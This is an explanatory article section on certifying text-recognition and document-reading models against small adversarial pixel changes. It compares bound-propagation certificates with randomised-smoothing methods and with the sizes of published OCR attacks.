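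Extra layers also make a transformer harder to certify. ViTSTR's average at 0.005 fell from 55.4% with five transformer blocks to 43.3% with six.

Certifying one image took an average of 14 seconds for ViTSTR, 49 for the CTC model and 92 for the attention model, on a server with six graphics cards. A toll operator with 100,000 plates a day would need about 16 such servers to certify them all at ViTSTR's speed, if each server handled one image at a time.

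The models are also much smaller than those in ordinary use. The CTC and attention models have about 500,000 parameters each and ViTSTR has about 700,000, each less than a tenth as many as CRNN. The published ViTSTR models were too large for the experiment. Shao and colleagues found it infeasible to certify a feature network followed by more than one LSTM layer, but text recognition models used in practice often have several bidirectional LSTM layers.

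All three models had undergone adversarial training. In a separate comparison at a budget of 0.003, this training greatly increased the share of certified words but lowered accuracy. For the CTC and attention models, accuracy fell markedly once the training attacks exceeded 0.05, while the certified share rose little further. ViTSTR's best compromise was around 0.025. The percentages in the table exclude words that a model misread even in the unaltered image, so a model can have a larger share of its words certified and still read fewer words correctly.

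When Shao and colleagues kept only words that the model read with high confidence, the certified share rose to nearly 100%. An operator could use confidence to decide which images are worth the time to certify, but high confidence alone doesn't prove that no small change would alter the text.

### Certified budgets and real attacks

The certified budgets are far smaller than those of most attacks on complete systems. Shao and colleagues don't state the scale of their pixel values. The following table assumes a scale from 0 to 1. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, as in some text readers, the figures in the first two rows would be half as large.

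| Work | Largest change to a pixel, in steps out of 255 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, budget 0.005 | 1.3 | 29% to 55% of words certified, depending on the model |
| Shao and colleagues, budget 0.01 | 2.6 | 26% certified, for ViTSTR only |
| Sun and colleagues, attack on DeepSeek-OCR | 8 | No success on nine pages |
| Pintore and colleagues, attack on Pix2Struct | 8 | Chosen answer to one question nearly every time |
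| Pintore and colleagues, attack on Donut | 32 | Chosen answer just under 80% of the time |
| *AIRRI*, black-box attacks | 8 to 64 | Little effect on two of three readers up to 16 |
| Xu, Feng and colleagues, attack on Baidu's card reader | 96 | At least 80% of names and numbers wrong |

The gap is narrower for white-box attacks on cropped words. When Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked CRNN and four other recognisers, the average change would have been less than 3 steps per pixel if spread evenly. But their attacks limited the total change, so individual pixels could change by much more than the certificates allow.

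Budgets of 0.001 and 0.003 are smaller than one step, so an ordinary image file can't store such a change directly. They still have some meaning because the system shrinks the picture before reading it. If it averages four pixels into one, changing one of the four by a single step changes the result by a quarter of a step.

Many practical attacks fall outside any budget of this kind. A speck of dirt or a pixel flip on a cheque can turn a pixel from white to black, a change of 1. The theorems on binary images allow such flips, but they cover classifiers that can't read handwriting. STR-Cert starts from a finished crop, so it doesn't cover a printed border around a plate that makes the detector draw the wrong box. Even moving the crop sideways by one pixel can change pixel values at the edges of the characters by far more than 0.01.

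Shao and colleagues also tried to certify readings against small rotations, such as those from a slightly tilted camera, but couldn't certify a single image in a reasonable time. A wide range of angles leaves almost every pixel uncertain, so the method has to split the range into many parts. They estimate that a finer split could take weeks per image. They expect the straightening stage to handle rotation well, but couldn't prove it.

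### Proofs by adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids following bounds through the network. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, reads them all and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation can't shift the results much, because the noisy copies of the original and the altered image overlap heavily. If the most common answer has a probability p above one half, no change with an L2 size below

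R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can replace it. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a high chosen probability, such as 99.9%, instead of with certainty. It also applies to the vote and not to the original reader.

This method works for models of any design, but with long texts, one output rarely gets clearly more votes than the others. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so they voted on each word separately. Together with training on noisy speech, this kept one recogniser's word error rate at 12% under noise that had raised it to 63%. Targeted attacks then needed perturbations about ten times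 as large. Olivier and Raj tested resistance to attacks designed with the defence in mind, but they did not calculate a certificate for the transcripts.

An ordinary vote can work for a number plate because the text is short. If a reader gets each of six characters right 95% of the time under noise, and the errors are independent, it reads the whole plate correctly 74% of the time. With σ at 0.25, or about 64 steps of noise, the certified radius R is about 0.16. In a 20 × 100 image, that covers a change of nearly one step to every pixel, which is within STR-Cert's range. On a page of 1,000 characters, a reader with 99.9% accuracy per character gets the full text right only 37% of the time, which is too low for a certificate.

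Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, offer a weaker guarantee for complex outputs. Their method looks for an output close to at least half of the noisy results, then proves that a perturbation can move this output by no more than a certain distance. They tested it on face detection and image generation, not on text. For a face detector, they guaranteed that the box around a face would overlap the original by at least 80%.

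The method could in principle apply to text, because edit distance meets its mathematical requirements. But edit distance is a whole number, and the proof multiplies the measured distance by two or three. If the noisy readings disagree enough to make that distance one edit, the guarantee would allow two or three wrong characters, which might be acceptable in a page of prose but not in an amount of money.

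*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups a vision-language model's answers before counting the votes. A second language model decides whether two answers mean the same thing, or whether an answer is harmful. With 100 noisy copies, the method took 2.8 seconds on four graphics cards and gave about half the certified radius it gave with 10,000 copies. The experiments tested whether LLaVA 1.6 would refuse harmful requests and did not test document reading.

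A document system could use this approach for one field at a time, counting two answers as equal only if the extracted totals match exactly, but page size would still be a problem. If 99% of noisy copies give the same total with σ at 0.5, the noise level Seferis and colleagues used, R is about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 3.1 million values of a 1,024 × 1,024 colour page, that covers a change of only about a sixth of a step to each value. Noise that strong would probably also make small print unreadable.

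Another kind of proof applies to the software that receives the text. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies that a text classifier's output stays the same after a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions in its input. This guarantee could cover a program that sorts film reviews after OCR, however the attacker changed the image, as long as the OCR output contained few enough errors. It can't help a payment system that needs the exact amount.
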